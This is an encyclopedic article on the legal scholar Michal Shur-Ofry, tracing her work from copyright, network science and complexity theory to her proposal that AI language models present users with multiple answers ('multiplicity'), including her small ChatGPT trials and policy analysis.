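# Michal Shur-Ofry: legal career and path from intellectual property to AI governance

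## Legal training, practice and academic posts

Michal Shur-Ofry is an Israeli legal scholar and associate professor at the Faculty of Law of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She works on intellectual property, law and technology, and what lawyers can learn from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Her best-known proposal about artificial intelligence is that an AI system should show its users that a question has several answers, or at least alert them that other answers exist. She calls this principle "multiplicity."

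The proposal concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of existing text, fitting it to statistical patterns, above all which words tend to follow which. The model then composes a reply to a prompt piece by piece from likely continuations. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of the worry was about false or misleading output. In *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, Shur-Ofry (2023) instead examined how a model can affect people's view of the world even when its answers are accurate and useful. Asked for important figures of the nineteenth century, ChatGPT gave names like Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria. These answers are not wrong, but they are predictable and lean heavily towards the English-speaking world. The Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) attributes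 this to training data that are mostly in English and to the models' tendency to repeat whatever is frequent in the data.

Shur-Ofry, a copyright scholar, entered debates on AI policy with this argument. By then she had been writing about popularity and cultural diversity for more than a decade, and for some of that time she was not a full-time academic.

### Degrees and doctorate

Shur-Ofry earned her first law degree (LL.B.) magna cum laude at the Hebrew University, and later her doctorate there. She earned her master's degree (LL.M.) with Merit at University College London, where she held a Chevening–Sainer scholarship. Chevening is the British government's scholarship scheme for students from abroad.

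Shur-Ofry's doctorate was about copyright. Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a novel, song, film or computer program, the exclusive right to copy, publish and adapt it for a long but limited time. It protects the way the author expressed something, but anyone can use the underlying facts and ideas. The usual justification is economic. A novel that took years to write can be copied in minutes, so if anyone could sell copies from the first day, fewer people could afford to write. But copyright also makes readers pay more and leaves later authors with less to build on, and scholars disagree about how much protection is worth those drawbacks.

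Shur-Ofry disputed one of the charges made in that debate, that copyright harms cultural diversity by letting large media companies spend heavily on marketing a few hits, in her article *זכויות יוצרים ומגוון תרבותי* (Hebrew for "Copyright and Cultural Diversity"). She also doubted that narrowing copyright would do much to spread the public's attention more widely. The article draws partly on her doctoral work, written under Professor Joshua Weisman. She expected to publish that work in 2010 as a book, *Popularity and Networks in Copyright Law*, with the Hebrew University's Sacher Institute and the legal publisher Nevo. A later university profile lists one book by her, presumably this one.

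### Networks and complex systems

The word "networks" in that title reflects her training in network science, which law faculties do not normally provide. A network is a set of things and the links between them, such as people and their acquaintances or web pages and their hyperlinks. Network science studies how the pattern of those links affects what spreads or succeeds. For the cultural diversity article, Shur-Ofry combined three bodies of this research. Sociologists had studied how people in a social network influence one another's preferences. Economists had studied goods like the telephone and the fax machine, which become more useful to each owner as more people own one. Mathematicians and physicists had looked for regularities in large networks of any kind.

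Many networks are also complex systems, meaning that they have many interacting parts and their overall behaviour cannot be worked out by studying each part separately. *Law and Complexity*, a research page of the Information Law Institute at New York University's law school, includes cities, the internet, biological systems and financial networks among its examples. A bank run shows two distinctive features of such systems, feedback and a tipping point. Each withdrawal gives the next depositor a reason to withdraw too. A few withdrawals make no difference, but past a certain number the bank fails, although no single depositor wanted that or could have caused it alone.

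In a complex system, effects need not be proportionate to causes, so a new rule may change almost nothing or have far greater effects than its drafters intended. The institute also considers the law itself a complex system, since court cases, statutes and academic papers all influence one another.

### Practice as an intellectual property lawyer

Before 2013 Shur-Ofry was a partner in an Israeli law firm, which she describes as prominent but does not name, and headed its intellectual property practice. Intellectual property includes patents as well as copyright. A patent covers an invention, such as a drug, a machine or a manufacturing process. For a limited term, usually twenty years from the application, nobody else may make, use or sell the invention without the owner's permission. In exchange, the inventor must publish how it works. The invention must also be new and not obvious to a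 specialist. The rationale is similar to that for copyright, except that the investment being protected is research spending rather than an author's time. In *Connect the Dots*, Shur-Ofry (2017) called patent law "a principal legal tool for promoting innovation", but argued that it does not consistently recognize inventions that combine several disciplines.

Shur-Ofry was publishing research well before she took an academic post. Her Hebrew book chapter on the protection of software came out in 2009. *Databases and Dynamism* (Shur-Ofry, 2011) dealt with copyright in databases, which does not extend to the facts inside them but can cover how the compiler selected and arranged those facts. Legal scholars had mostly argued about access to the facts. Shur-Ofry thought the arrangement deserved more attention, because other people's categories influence how we perceive the world and we seldom notice.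 Twelve years later, she wrote in much the same way about the unseen human judgements that go into an LLM.

On the *About* page of her website, Shur-Ofry briefly explains that she left practice because of a fascination with interdisciplinary work, with normative questions (what the law ought to be) and with "the 'big picture' of legal analysis". This is believable, given what she had already been writing. A practising lawyer has to find out what copyright law allows a client to do, and clients will rarely pay for an answer to whether the law is right about how culture works.

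Shur-Ofry's experience in legal practice shows in her research. In *More on IP and Innovation*, she describes a paper she co-wrote which suggests that, although lawyers aim for the most detailed contract possible, some ambiguity may be better in certain circumstances. Its case study is intellectual property licences, which let others use a protected work or invention. She and Ofer Tur-Sinai also reviewed twenty years of Israeli judgments to see how often a claimant with no specific intellectual property right could still win by arguing that a rival had been unjustly enriched, a question a working litigator would ask.

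### The Hebrew University since 2013

Shur-Ofry joined the Hebrew University's law faculty on the tenure track in 2013. Israeli universities have four main ranks: lecturer, senior lecturer, associate professor and full professor. An older Hebrew University profile, *Michal Shur-Ofry*, lists her as a senior lecturer with tenure. It is undated but mentions a prize from 2015, so it was written in that year or later. She was an associate professor by 2023, when she circulated the first draft of the multiplicity article, so she was promoted between 2015 and 2023. She still held that rank in the Information Law Institute's *People*, a list for the academic year 2026–27. Israeli publications call her "Prof.", but Israelis use that title for both associate and full professors, so it does not indicate a further promotion.

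Her work won the Israeli Junior Scholars Workshop prize in 2014 and the Stanford International Junior Scholars Workshop prize in 2015. She was early in her academic career but had already run a department in a law firm.

At the university, she was involved from 2016 in Biodesign, a medical innovation programme, and in the Cyber-law Center. She became head of the law faculty's research committee in 2017 and joined the work of Huji-Innovate, the university's centre for innovation and entrepreneurship, in 2019. These starting dates come from her *About* page, which lists all four roles as current. Parts of the page are several years old, so it is poor evidence that she holds any of them in 2026.

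On the same page, Shur-Ofry gives her interests as innovation and intellectual property, and the intersection of law and complexity, and does not mention AI. The newer version of the Hebrew University's profile, *Michal Shur-Ofry*, lists law and technology first among her fields and adds policy responses to the "systemic effects" of AI, meaning effects on society as a whole rather than harm to a particular user. She also regularly collaborates with physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists, according to the profile.

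Shur-Ofry had published on AI and culture about two years before ChatGPT came out. In *Copyright and Collective Memory*, she summarises two papers she wrote with the copyright scholar Guy Pessach. The Israeli Science Foundation supported the first, a 2018 paper on copyright law and the memory of the Holocaust. The second, *Robotic Collective Memory* (2020), is about the role of robots and AI in how societies remember their past.

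By 16 December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Shur-Ofry was asking it about Multivac, the all-knowing computer in Isaac Asimov's stories, and she opened her draft with the replies. She discussed the subject at a roundtable on chatbots at the Hebrew University's Cybersecurity Center in January 2023, and at two more events by the end of May. The article appeared in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 2025. In a Hebrew companion piece published the same year, she applied the idea to Israel's AI policy.

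It is harder to judge how widely other scholars have taken up the work. Her Hebrew University research profile shows one citation for the Indiana article in Scopus, a large citation database, and nine for a 2021 paper with Ofer Malcai on how community gardens spread through social contagion. The count is weak evidence because it is undated, the article is recent, and Scopus covers American law reviews patchily. Still, multiplicity is not an established doctrine with a large literature behind it.

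### New York University and the treatise

Shur-Ofry also has a visiting affiliation with the Information Law Institute at New York University (NYU), alongside her post in Jerusalem. The institute listed her as a Visiting Faculty Fellow in an earlier staff list, and the Hebrew University used the same title in August 2025. She is among the institute's faculty and senior research fellows for 2026–27.

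The institute suits her work well. Its faculty director, Katherine Strandburg, was a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory before becoming a lawyer, and specialises in innovation policy and information privacy. Law and complexity is one of the institute's lines of research, and its members use network science and agent-based modelling. In agent-based modelling, a researcher programs many simulated individuals with simple rules and observes what they produce together, in order to test a legal rule on them before it is enacted. The institute's selected publications in this line include two AI papers that Shur-Ofry co-wrote, one on making the answers of LLMs more varied and one on what AI regulators can learn from complexity science.

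She also teaches the approach. With Strandburg, she supervised an NYU master's thesis by Nofar Flora Shemla Kadosh, who used complex systems theory to study the trade in non-consensual intimate images on the messaging service Telegram. The thesis is a fair example of how the theory might help lawyers, because criminal law tends to focus on an offender and a victim, while this trade depends on many people who each do a little and on the links between them.

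Her largest project in the field is a book, *Law and Complexity: An Introduction*, for Cambridge University Press. She had earlier written an article on whether complexity theory could illuminate the whole of intellectual property law, from the test of obviousness in patents to celebrities' rights in their own image. The book has a wider scope, and her published research already applies the same tools to contracts, property and international law. Since 2024, a text under the book's title has been on SSRN, an online repository where legal scholars post work before publication. In the institute's list for 2026–27, the book is still forthcoming and she is still working on it.

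## Popularity, networks and complexity in intellectual property law

In her early articles, Shur-Ofry asks why a few books, songs and programs become so much more popular than the rest, and whether the law should treat them differently once they do. She bases her account of popularity on network research.

### Winner-take-all dynamics and the long tail

In many networks, a new link is more likely to go to a point that already has many links. Shur-Ofry applied this to culture in her Hebrew article on cultural diversity, treating books as the points of a network and readers' choices as the links. A book with many readers is more likely to gain another than a book with none. People have sensible reasons to choose what is already popular. They can't sample everything, so a popular film looks like a safe choice, and watching it gives them something to talk about at work.

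Because people pay attention to what others chose, thousands of choices produce winner-take-all dynamics, in which a few works get most of the success. On a graph that ranks works from most to least popular, the curve starts high, drops steeply and then runs almost flat for a long way. The flat stretch is the long tail, the many works that each receive a little attention.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the mechanism in an experiment published in 2006. Their artificial music market was a website where about 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers put the others into eight separate "worlds", where each person also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs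 and no downloads.

Downloads were more unequal in the worlds where people could see earlier choices, and more unequal still when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. One song that ranked 26th among people choosing independently came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

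Shur-Ofry stresses that hits emerged in this market even though it had neither copyright constraints nor advertising. She cites the same pattern among blogs whose authors want no payment, and in four European countries' music curricula, which concentrate on a handful of composers, such as Bach and Mozart, whose music has long been free to copy.

### Narrower copyright for icons and standards

In *Popularity as a Factor in Copyright Law* (2009), Shur-Ofry asked what this means for the most successful works. Her starting premise, in her own summary, is that "success is a network phenomenon". If so, a hit owes its value partly to its author and partly to the public that converged on it.

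The next premise is that a work can become so popular that nothing else can replace it. This happens with technical standards because people who exchange files need the program that everyone else has. They may stay with it even if they think a rival is better, which economists call lock-in. Cultural icons are also hard to replace, because they act as a shared vocabulary. An artist who wants to comment on what Barbie represents cannot make the point with an unknown doll. An exclusive right over such a work therefore gives its owner more power than the same right over an ordinary novel, which most readers could swap for another. The conclusion, which Shur-Ofry also states in the Hebrew article, is that copyright should protect a work less once it has become a cultural or functional standard.

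This would change the rule that a worldwide hit and an unread novel get the same scope of protection. A court could apply the idea when deciding whether a use is fair and so needs no permission. Disney, for example, relied on copyright when it refused to let the Israeli cartoonist Dudu Geva show Donald Duck in an Israeli sun hat. If popularity narrowed protection, Donald Duck's fame would have counted in Geva's favour.

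One objection is that popularity is hard to measure. Sales, downloads and surveys can give different results, and the winner-take-all curve has no obvious cutoff between a hit and an icon. Courts do handle similar questions, though. Trademark law gives famous brands extra protection, and patent courts hear evidence of an invention's commercial success. Mickey Mouse would be easy to classify as an icon, but the owners of works just below that level could not know in advance how much protection they had.

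The objection that authors need the reward of success is harder to answer, since it rests on the usual economic case for copyright, which *Copyright and Attention Scarcity* restates. Winner-take-all dynamics strengthen that case, because a publisher that loses money on most books depends on the few that sell. Shur-Ofry gives the example of a poor author whose book about wizards earns a fortune in film rights, thanks to copyright. The music experiment supports a partial reply, because if luck helps determine which works succeed, some of their income is a windfall. But a smaller reward can still discourage authors and publishers, just as people buy fewer lottery tickets when the jackpot shrinks, even though the winner is random. So her proposal is most convincing for works that have already repaid their costs, and for uses like parody or software compatibility that seldom replace a sale of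 the original.

### Why less copyright may not bring more diversity

Shur-Ofry doubts that narrower copyright would also spread attention more widely. After the Hebrew article, she returned to these doubts in a book chapter, *Copyright, Complexity, and Cultural Diversity: A Skeptic's View* (2012). She accepts that copyright restricts authors who want to build on existing works, as it did Geva. Her doubts are about which existing works audiences choose.

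Shur-Ofry expects that if the copyright in Mickey Mouse expired, other companies would start selling Mickey Mouse products, prices would fall and the character would gain even more fans. She thinks his young fans would be unlikely to turn to West African art instead. Her critics answer that, in the longer run, media companies with less copyright income would spend less on marketing their hits. She thinks they overrate marketing. Rap spread around the world even though American radio stations boycotted it in its early years and the established record companies ignored it for about a decade.

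She also points to the long tail, the writer Chris Anderson's argument that niche works were gaining a larger share of demand because online shops can stock far more titles than physical ones. If Anderson was right, diversity grew while copyright stayed the same. She notes that the evidence was disputed even then, because the business scholar Anita Elberse found that online selling made hits relatively stronger.

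Her last argument compares France with the United States. The sociologist Michèle Lamont found more interest in high culture in France, and French copyright is no narrower than American copyright. Lamont attributes the difference partly to schools, public broadcasting and state funding of culture.

A few hits can therefore dominate without copyright. Copyright may still add to their dominance, and comparing two countries that differ in so many ways cannot settle whether it does. Shur-Ofry claims only that nobody has shown how narrowing copyright would produce diversity, not that copyright plays no role, and this limited claim holds up well. Pager (2019), in *Does Copyright Help or Harm Cultural Diversity in the Digital Age?*, reviewed the later theory and evidence and favoured modest protection.

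Her scepticism is compatible with her proposal about icons. Narrower protection would give people more freedom to use works they already share, and might well make those works even more popular.

### Innovation that breaks with what came before

Experts can converge on familiar ideas, much as audiences converge on familiar songs. In *Non-Linear Innovation* (2016), Shur-Ofry wrote about innovation that contradicts a field's beliefs instead of adding to them. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called such changes in science paradigm shifts. Shur-Ofry argued that intellectual property scholars had concentrated on gradual progress, in which each inventor builds on earlier work.

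Her main example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 discovered a kind of crystal that, according to textbooks, could not exist. Shechtman had to leave his research team, and Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel Prizes, dismissed the finding as the work of "quasi-scientists". Shechtman won the Nobel Prize for it in 2011. Stories like this are weak evidence of bias, because we forget the many rejected ideas that turned out to be wrong. She also cites more systematic research. In one study of biomedical grants, reviewers gave lower ratings to more novel proposals. In an analysis of 17.9 million papers, those most likely to have high impact added a little novelty to very conventional material.

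Several scientists had observed quasicrystals before Shechtman but discarded the result. Shur-Ofry argues that researchers must know their field thoroughly, including its errors and failed experiments, to recognize that an anomaly matters. Yet inventors can leave their failures out of their patents. She bases her proposals, most of which concern American law, on researchers' need for access to this knowledge, the slow spread of unfamiliar ideas, and research on what breakthrough patents have in common.

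| Legal rule | Position she describes | Change she favours |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental use of patented inventions | US courts exclude almost all research, even at universities | Allow tests that look for errors in an invention |
| Patent disclosure | Inventors need not reveal what failed | Offer incentives to those who do |
| Commercial success | Quick sales help to show that an invention was not obvious | Stop counting them |
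| New combinations | Knowledge from a remote field counts less against a patent | Treat rare combinations as positive evidence for a patent |
| Fair use in copyright | Courts disagree about art that borrows an image without criticising it | Protect broader social criticism too |
| Resale royalties for artists | Many countries have them, but the US has no federal right | Adopt them, because unconventional art sells late |

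The resale royalty in the last row would have helped the painter Robert Rauschenberg, who sold a picture for $900 in 1958. Its owners resold it for $85,000 fifteen years later. Some of the proposals weaken the rights of intellectual property owners, while the resale royalty adds a new right.

The case for rewarding new combinations, which she took further in *Connect the Dots* a year later, relies on studies that define a breakthrough as a patent that many later patents cite. If a field resists an idea for decades, citations will be slow to arrive, so these studies may miss the inventions she most wants to help. She also considers the risk of granting patents for ideas that turn out to be wrong, and replies that nobody will license a failure. This seems hasty, because the owner of a patent on a useless product may still be able to sue someone whose later product works.

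*Non-Linear Innovation* also contains an early use of "multiplicity", the word she later chose for her AI principle. She wrote that the hard sciences are "particularly uncomfortable with multiplicity and dissent", and that their textbooks tend to present one complete body of knowledge, whereas the arts often discuss opposing views together. Multiplicity here means that several incompatible views coexist in a field. In the same year she used the word in the title of a commentary, *On Interactions, Multiplicity, and Balance*, on Abraham Drassinower's book *What's Wrong with Copying?* There the word was part of a debate in copyright theory about authors and copying.

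Shur-Ofry had already described multiplicity and diversity (*ribui* and *migvan*) as vital to democracy in the Hebrew article of about 2010, because meeting other views encourages tolerance even in people who reject those views. The same two words appear in the title of her 2025 article on Israel's AI policy, which the Hebrew University lists among her publications.

### Useful ambiguity in licences

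In *Constructive Ambiguity*, Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai (2015) use economic analysis, complexity theory and a range of intellectual property licences to work out when a vague contract clause is better than a detailed one. They separate the core of a deal from its periphery by judging, at the time of signing, how probable an issue is, how significant it would be and when it would arise. They conclude that ambiguity is generally a bad idea at the core and often efficient at the periphery.

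Suppose a university licenses a patented sensor to a maker of heart monitors, and the contract says, "If the licensee uses the sensor outside medicine, the parties will agree a reasonable royalty." When they sign, such use looks unlikely, small and years away. Setting rates for cars, toys and farm machinery would cost a lot in lawyers' fees, and the list would probably omit whatever product eventually appeared. "Reasonable" is good enough for these uses, but it would be a poor choice for the royalty on heart monitors, which is certain to matter from the first sale.

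They think courts should follow the same distinction and be more tolerant of vagueness at the periphery. Courts should judge whether a clause is peripheral from the time of signing, because once the parties are in court over car sensors, the clause will look central to everyone. But a vague clause moves some of the expense from drafting to litigation, so the parties save money only if the dispute is as unlikely as they thought.

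### Community gardens and Covid-19

Shur-Ofry applied the method outside intellectual property with Ofer Malcai, who had earlier published research in physics. Their January 2021 article on community gardens is a case study of how cooperation spreads. These gardens depend on shared work, which each neighbour is tempted to leave to the others. Social contagion, an analogy with disease, would mean that one garden makes others more likely, as people see that it can be done and copy it. Malcai and Shur-Ofry later cited the study as an example of fractal spread, in which dense clusters with gaps between them appear at both small and large scales. Clusters alone would not prove contagion, because similar neighbourhoods might start gardens independently.

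In *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021) examined proportionality, the test courts use to weigh a restriction on people's rights against the harm it prevents. They argued that the test assumes harm that is stable or grows steadily. But recorded Covid-19 cases in Britain rose from 13 on 24 February 2020 to 677 on 9 March and 12,647 on 23 March. Closing the borders could have helped a great deal on 24 February but hardly at all by 23 March.

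Malcai and Shur-Ofry proposed an "inverse proportionality test", under which harsh measures may be easier to justify early, when the harm is least visible, than later. New Zealand's lockdown before its first Covid-19 death would pass the test. Israel's second border closure, in September 2020, might fail, because the country already had tens of thousands of active cases. The danger is that governments would have the most freedom to restrict rights when they had the least evidence. Malcai and Shur-Ofry would limit the test to risks that multiply quickly and threaten society as a whole. That helps, but at the start of an outbreak it is often unclear whether the risk is of that kind.

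They are more persuasive about how to read evidence. A study of more than 3,000 people at an Oslo gym found no infections, and the Israeli parliament received it as evidence that gyms were safe. Oslo had almost no new cases at the time, so the study was weak evidence of what would happen when the virus was common.

Malcai and Shur-Ofry used case counts and a gym study, all data collected by others. They moved from those data to new legal tests by arguing from the general behaviour of complex systems. They acknowledge some weak points. They call their comparison of Greece, which locked down fast, with Spain, which did so gradually, only illustrative, and they say their picture of fractal spread in the United States rests largely on visual impression.

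That picture supports their advice on local lockdowns, which they think work best while outbreaks are few and separate. In April 2020, Israel's Supreme Court refused to narrow a lockdown of certain Jerusalem neighbourhoods to particular streets. They think the court was right, because the virus had already spread within the area. Once the virus is everywhere, they expect only a general lockdown to work.

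For vaccines, they suggested giving some priority to people with unusually many contacts, or whose contacts link separate groups. Finding these people could require phone or social media data, which privacy law restricts. One way to use less data is to pick people at random and then vaccinate their friends, who on average have more contacts than the people first picked.

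## Collective memory and the case for multiplicity in AI answers

Collective memory is a society's shared picture of its past. Many people born after the first moon landing would say they remember it, because they got the memory from school, family, museums and films. Two groups can also agree about what happened and remember it differently, as the Japanese and the Americans do with the bombing of Hiroshima. In her early work on AI, Shur-Ofry asks what changes when people get these memories from machines.

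### Virtual witnesses and memory fiduciaries

*Robotic Collective Memory*, by Shur-Ofry and Pessach, takes its main example from the Shoah Foundation at the University of Southern California, which records survivors of the Holocaust and other genocides. To make a virtual witness, the foundation films a survivor answering as many as 2,000 questions. When a student asks a question, software finds the best-fitting recorded answer and plays it back word for word. A class can, for example, watch a recording of Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor, singing the lullaby his mother sang to him.

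Every museum display reflects somebody's choices, but visitors are less likely to notice them when a face on a screen is talking to them. The foundation chose the survivors, the questions and the camera angles, and trained the software that picks the answers. Survivors telling their own stories also decide what matters, whereas a virtual witness covers only what the audience thinks to ask. The other main worry was tampering. When a reporter put a Holocaust denier's claim to the virtual Gutter, the recorded reply was that deniers are as bad as the perpetrators, but a hacker could substitute a very different reply.

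Shur-Ofry and Pessach also imagined a system that would merge hundreds of testimonies about the Vietnam War into one "ultimate witness" and write new answers where the testimonies had gaps. LLMs now do something similar when people ask them about the war.

Their remedy adapts the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who must act loyally and carefully towards those who depend on them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had proposed extending such duties to companies that collect personal data. Shur-Ofry and Pessach would extend them to "memory fiduciaries", the organisations that present the past through AI. These organisations would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, explain how the system works and take reasonable steps to protect it from hacking. A duty of integrity would also forbid them to distort the material or knowingly depart from accepted historical truths.

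Critics of Balkin's proposal objected that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Shur-Ofry and Pessach replied that the conflict is milder in this field, because museums and archives exist to serve the public. That answer is fair for the Shoah Foundation but helps little with a chatbot run for profit.

### AI rules that affect memory

Shur-Ofry returned to the subject in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory* (2025), after general chatbots had become a common source of information about the past. She concedes that it is far from clear whether large technology companies will put the public interest first. She also warns that an LLM can get events wrong, and that even when it gets them right it may repeat the majority's account and leave out a minority's. It also replaces letters, diaries and photographs with a summary, which she thinks is a particular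 loss for extreme events, because people find it hard to grasp a genocide from a paraphrase.

Shur-Ofry's main point is that rules made for other purposes will influence what societies remember. If competition policy keeps several models on the market, different people will encounter somewhat different accounts of the past. Governments can also pay for models trained in local languages, as Japan, Germany, France and South Korea have reportedly done. She thinks such models may be desirable alongside private ones, but warns that a state that chooses the training data could also influence what its citizens remember.

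Copyright lasts so long that it can stop an archive from digitising photographs that are several generations old, and undigitised material cannot become training data. Shur-Ofry and Pessach studied copyright's effect on the memory of the Holocaust in 2018. Shur-Ofry now suggests exceptions that would let museums and archives digitise whole collections. By her own account of LLMs, though, this would only be a start, because a rare diary can be in a model's training data and still never appear in its answers.

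### Why accurate answers can still narrow a view of the world

In the multiplicity article, Shur-Ofry explains why a model would leave out the diary. The argument covers only questions with a range of acceptable answers, such as requests for a recipe, a good television series or the leading figures of a century. Since many answers would do, the way developers build the model largely determines which one a user sees.

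Some of the influences are human decisions. Developers choose the mostly English training text, people rate the model's replies, and designers decide whether an answer appears as a friendly paragraph or a dry list. Word prediction is another influence. In the training text, the words "best television series" probably occur near *The Sopranos* more often than near the Scandinavian series *The Bridge*, an example from Shur-Ofry's Hebrew article. A model that follows those frequencies will tend to recommend *The Sopranos*.

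Newspapers, television and search engines also favour what is popular. Shur-Ofry expects LLMs to have a stronger influence because users are unusually ready to trust them, which she calls the "Multivac effect" after Asimov's computer. A search engine shows that it found thousands of pages, even if users read only the first ten, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer with no indication of the alternatives. People also tend to defer to machines and to treat those that converse as if they were people. Some users have said "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT.

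In the Hebrew article, Shur-Ofry notes that some chatbots had begun to cite their sources, though far from fully. Better references would weaken this part of the argument. She also expects the problem to grow as text written by LLMs appears on the web and becomes training data for later models. OpenAI raised a related concern in its report on GPT-4, that AI systems could entrench whole worldviews.

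Each answer may therefore be accurate and useful while the combined effect is harmful. If millions of people ask about the nineteenth century and get the same few names, other people and events will fade from collective memory. The least tested part of this argument is the claim that narrow answers narrow people's thinking. Shur-Ofry relies mostly on research about older media, such as the finding that formulaic television makes viewers want more of it. She also cites an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model affected people's own views, but promoting an opinion is different from leaving things out.

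Much of this comes from her copyright work, as the footnotes show. Shur-Ofry cites her 2009 and 2012 publications on winner-take-all dynamics. She cites the 2012 chapter again on the long tail, on the danger that a lack of diversity excludes people who do not fit the norm, and for the view that no single legal measure can produce diversity. Her new concern is that LLMs will eliminate the long tail, which survived alongside the hits in her earlier work.

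### The ChatGPT trials of 2022–23

Shur-Ofry illustrated the argument with small trials in December 2022 and January 2023. Forty people in Israel each asked ChatGPT for the three most important people of the nineteenth century, half in their own words and half using a fixed wording. The forty answers contained only 13 names. Lincoln, Napoleon, Queen Victoria and Darwin each appeared in most answers, and no Asian or African leader appeared. Most users would see even less variety because they wouldn't ask the same question forty times.

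Another 26 people asked ChatGPT for the best television series of the past twenty years. It named several every time, for a total of 211 choices, all English-language series from Britain or America. For comparison, Shur-Ofry used a Facebook thread in which an Israeli journalist had asked followers for their favourite series, counting replies until she reached 211 choices. About a third of the series in the thread came from countries other than Britain and America, including Israel, Turkey, Spain and South Korea. She also compared the 26 participants' own answers with an equal number of ChatGPT's choices.

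| Source of the answers | Choices counted | Different series |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all 26 answers | 211 | 21 |
| Facebook thread, 145 replies | 211 | 82 |
| ChatGPT, earliest answers only | 28 | 11 |
| The 26 participants themselves | 28 | 18 |

Shur-Ofry says the trials were small and do not support general statistical conclusions. The people on Facebook could see earlier replies, although that usually makes choices more alike. They also wrote mostly in Hebrew, while the participants questioned ChatGPT in English. The journalist asked people for their favourites, but the participants asked ChatGPT for the best, and favourites may well vary more than judgements of quality. In the smaller comparison, the participants answered the same question as ChatGPT, which avoids this last problem, and there was still a gap.

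Comparing one model with many people suits Shur-Ofry's concern about society as a whole because many people consult the same model, although one person asked 26 times would also repeat the same answers. The results come from an early version of ChatGPT and are not evidence about the models of 2026.

Her last example was a request for a kosher cheeseburger. Kosher rules forbid mixing meat and dairy, so ChatGPT suggested replacing the cheese. It offered a vegetable patty only when she asked for other options. Both answers solve the problem, but a user who stopped at the first would not have considered replacing the meat.

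### Design, second opinions and AI literacy

Under the principle of multiplicity, the cheeseburger answer would mention the vegetable patty, or at least tell the user there are other solutions. Shur-Ofry wants developers to build this into their products, as they already do with "privacy by design". In that approach, engineers consider privacy from the start and make the protective setting the default. She considers ChatGPT's "regenerate" button a simple example of multiplicity, because it shows users that another answer is possible. Another example, from Hebrew University's account of the published article, is an easy way for users to raise a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how varied its output is.

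She also suggests cautious wording. In the trials, ChatGPT sometimes said flatly that Napoleon, Queen Victoria and Lincoln were the most important people of the century. At other times it began by explaining that importance depends on one's criteria. She prefers the second kind of answer, but the example she quotes goes on to name the same three people. Users learn that the list is open to dispute, but not much about who else could be on it. Naming real alternatives would inform them better. To get such answers, she suggests training data from more languages and cultures, and perhaps eventually a method other than next-word prediction.

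Users could also get a "second opinion" from a competing model. This requires a market with several good models, and Shur-Ofry recognises that the cost of data and computing power favours a few large companies. She discusses competition law, compulsory data sharing and publicly funded models, which she compares to public broadcasting. The models would also have to differ from one another, because two companies' models may both recommend *The Sopranos* if they are trained on much the same text.

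She also recommends AI literacy, a basic understanding of how LLMs work and why their answers lean towards the popular. This could encourage people to ask follow-up questions. On its own it seems the weakest remedy, because she argues that people who receive a satisfactory answer rarely look for another.

In the 2023 draft, Shur-Ofry considers two legal routes. One would extend fiduciary duties to the providers of LLMs, because users trust them and cannot see how the answers are produced. She acknowledges that a user who asked for a recipe and got a good one could hardly prove a breach of duty. The other route, which she considers more straightforward, is to add multiplicity to AI regulation and to companies' ethical codes. The published article's abstract still includes the regulatory and ethical principles but does not mention fiduciary duties. However, she still recommended memory fiduciaries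 in her September 2025 essay.

### Transparency and the EU's AI Act

Many AI policies already require transparency and explainability, meaning that developers should disclose how a system works and give reasons for its output. Shur-Ofry agrees that this helps when an algorithm refuses someone a loan, because the explanation may reveal discrimination. But someone who receives a sensible television recommendation is unlikely to read about training data. Developers can seldom explain a particular answer, and even a perfect explanation would not change the recommendation.

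In her view, rules against bias do not solve the problem either, because they mostly protect individuals from discrimination. It would also be unreasonable to treat every mention of *The Sopranos* as bias. Security rules can make answers more reliable but do not necessarily make them more varied.

In the draft, she wrote that none of the main regulatory schemes explicitly included multiplicity or diversity. That claim needs qualifying for the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Recital 27, part of its introductory text, refers to ethical principles that experts drew up for the European Commission in 2019. Under one of them, people should develop and use AI in a way that includes diverse participants and promotes cultural diversity. Shur-Ofry acknowledges this in the Hebrew article and values it as explicit recognition of the issue.

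The Act encourages developers to follow the principles when they design systems and to include them in voluntary codes of conduct, but the recital imposes no duty on anyone. Promoting cultural diversity is also a broader and vaguer aim than telling a particular user that other answers exist. Multiplicity would still add something to European law, but Shur-Ofry can no longer say that the law overlooks diversity.

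### Israel's AI policy

In her Hebrew article, titled *Beyond Transparency* in English, Shur-Ofry argues that Israel has more to lose than larger countries. Israelis produce culture in Hebrew, Arabic, Russian, Amharic, Yiddish and other languages, and the total amount of text is small by world standards. She thinks its share of a model's answers could be even smaller than its share of the training data, because the model favours what is frequent. ChatGPT's 13 names did not include Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism, but some users of the social network X named him when her team asked them a similar question for a later study.

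Israel's government published non-binding AI principles in December 2023, covering matters such as equality, transparency, security and accountability. They mention varied training data only as a way to reduce discrimination. The government prefers to leave regulation to the authorities for each sector, such as health or finance. Its document treats recommending a film or song as low risk, and a medical diagnosis or credit decision as higher risk.

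Shur-Ofry objects that this contrast misses harm that builds up across society, though it makes sense for a single user, who loses little by watching a mediocre film. General chatbots would probably escape binding rules under this approach, since they do not belong to any one sector. She proposes adding multiplicity to the national principles.

She also argues against relying on personalisation or the market instead of regulation. A chatbot that knows a user's tastes might recommend a Scandinavian series instead of *The Sopranos*, but the user would still get one answer, and it would probably confirm their existing preferences. She doubts that the market will give companies enough reason to offer variety, because people used to mainstream answers may stop wanting anything else. This is plausible, but it depends on the same untested claim about how LLMs change their users.

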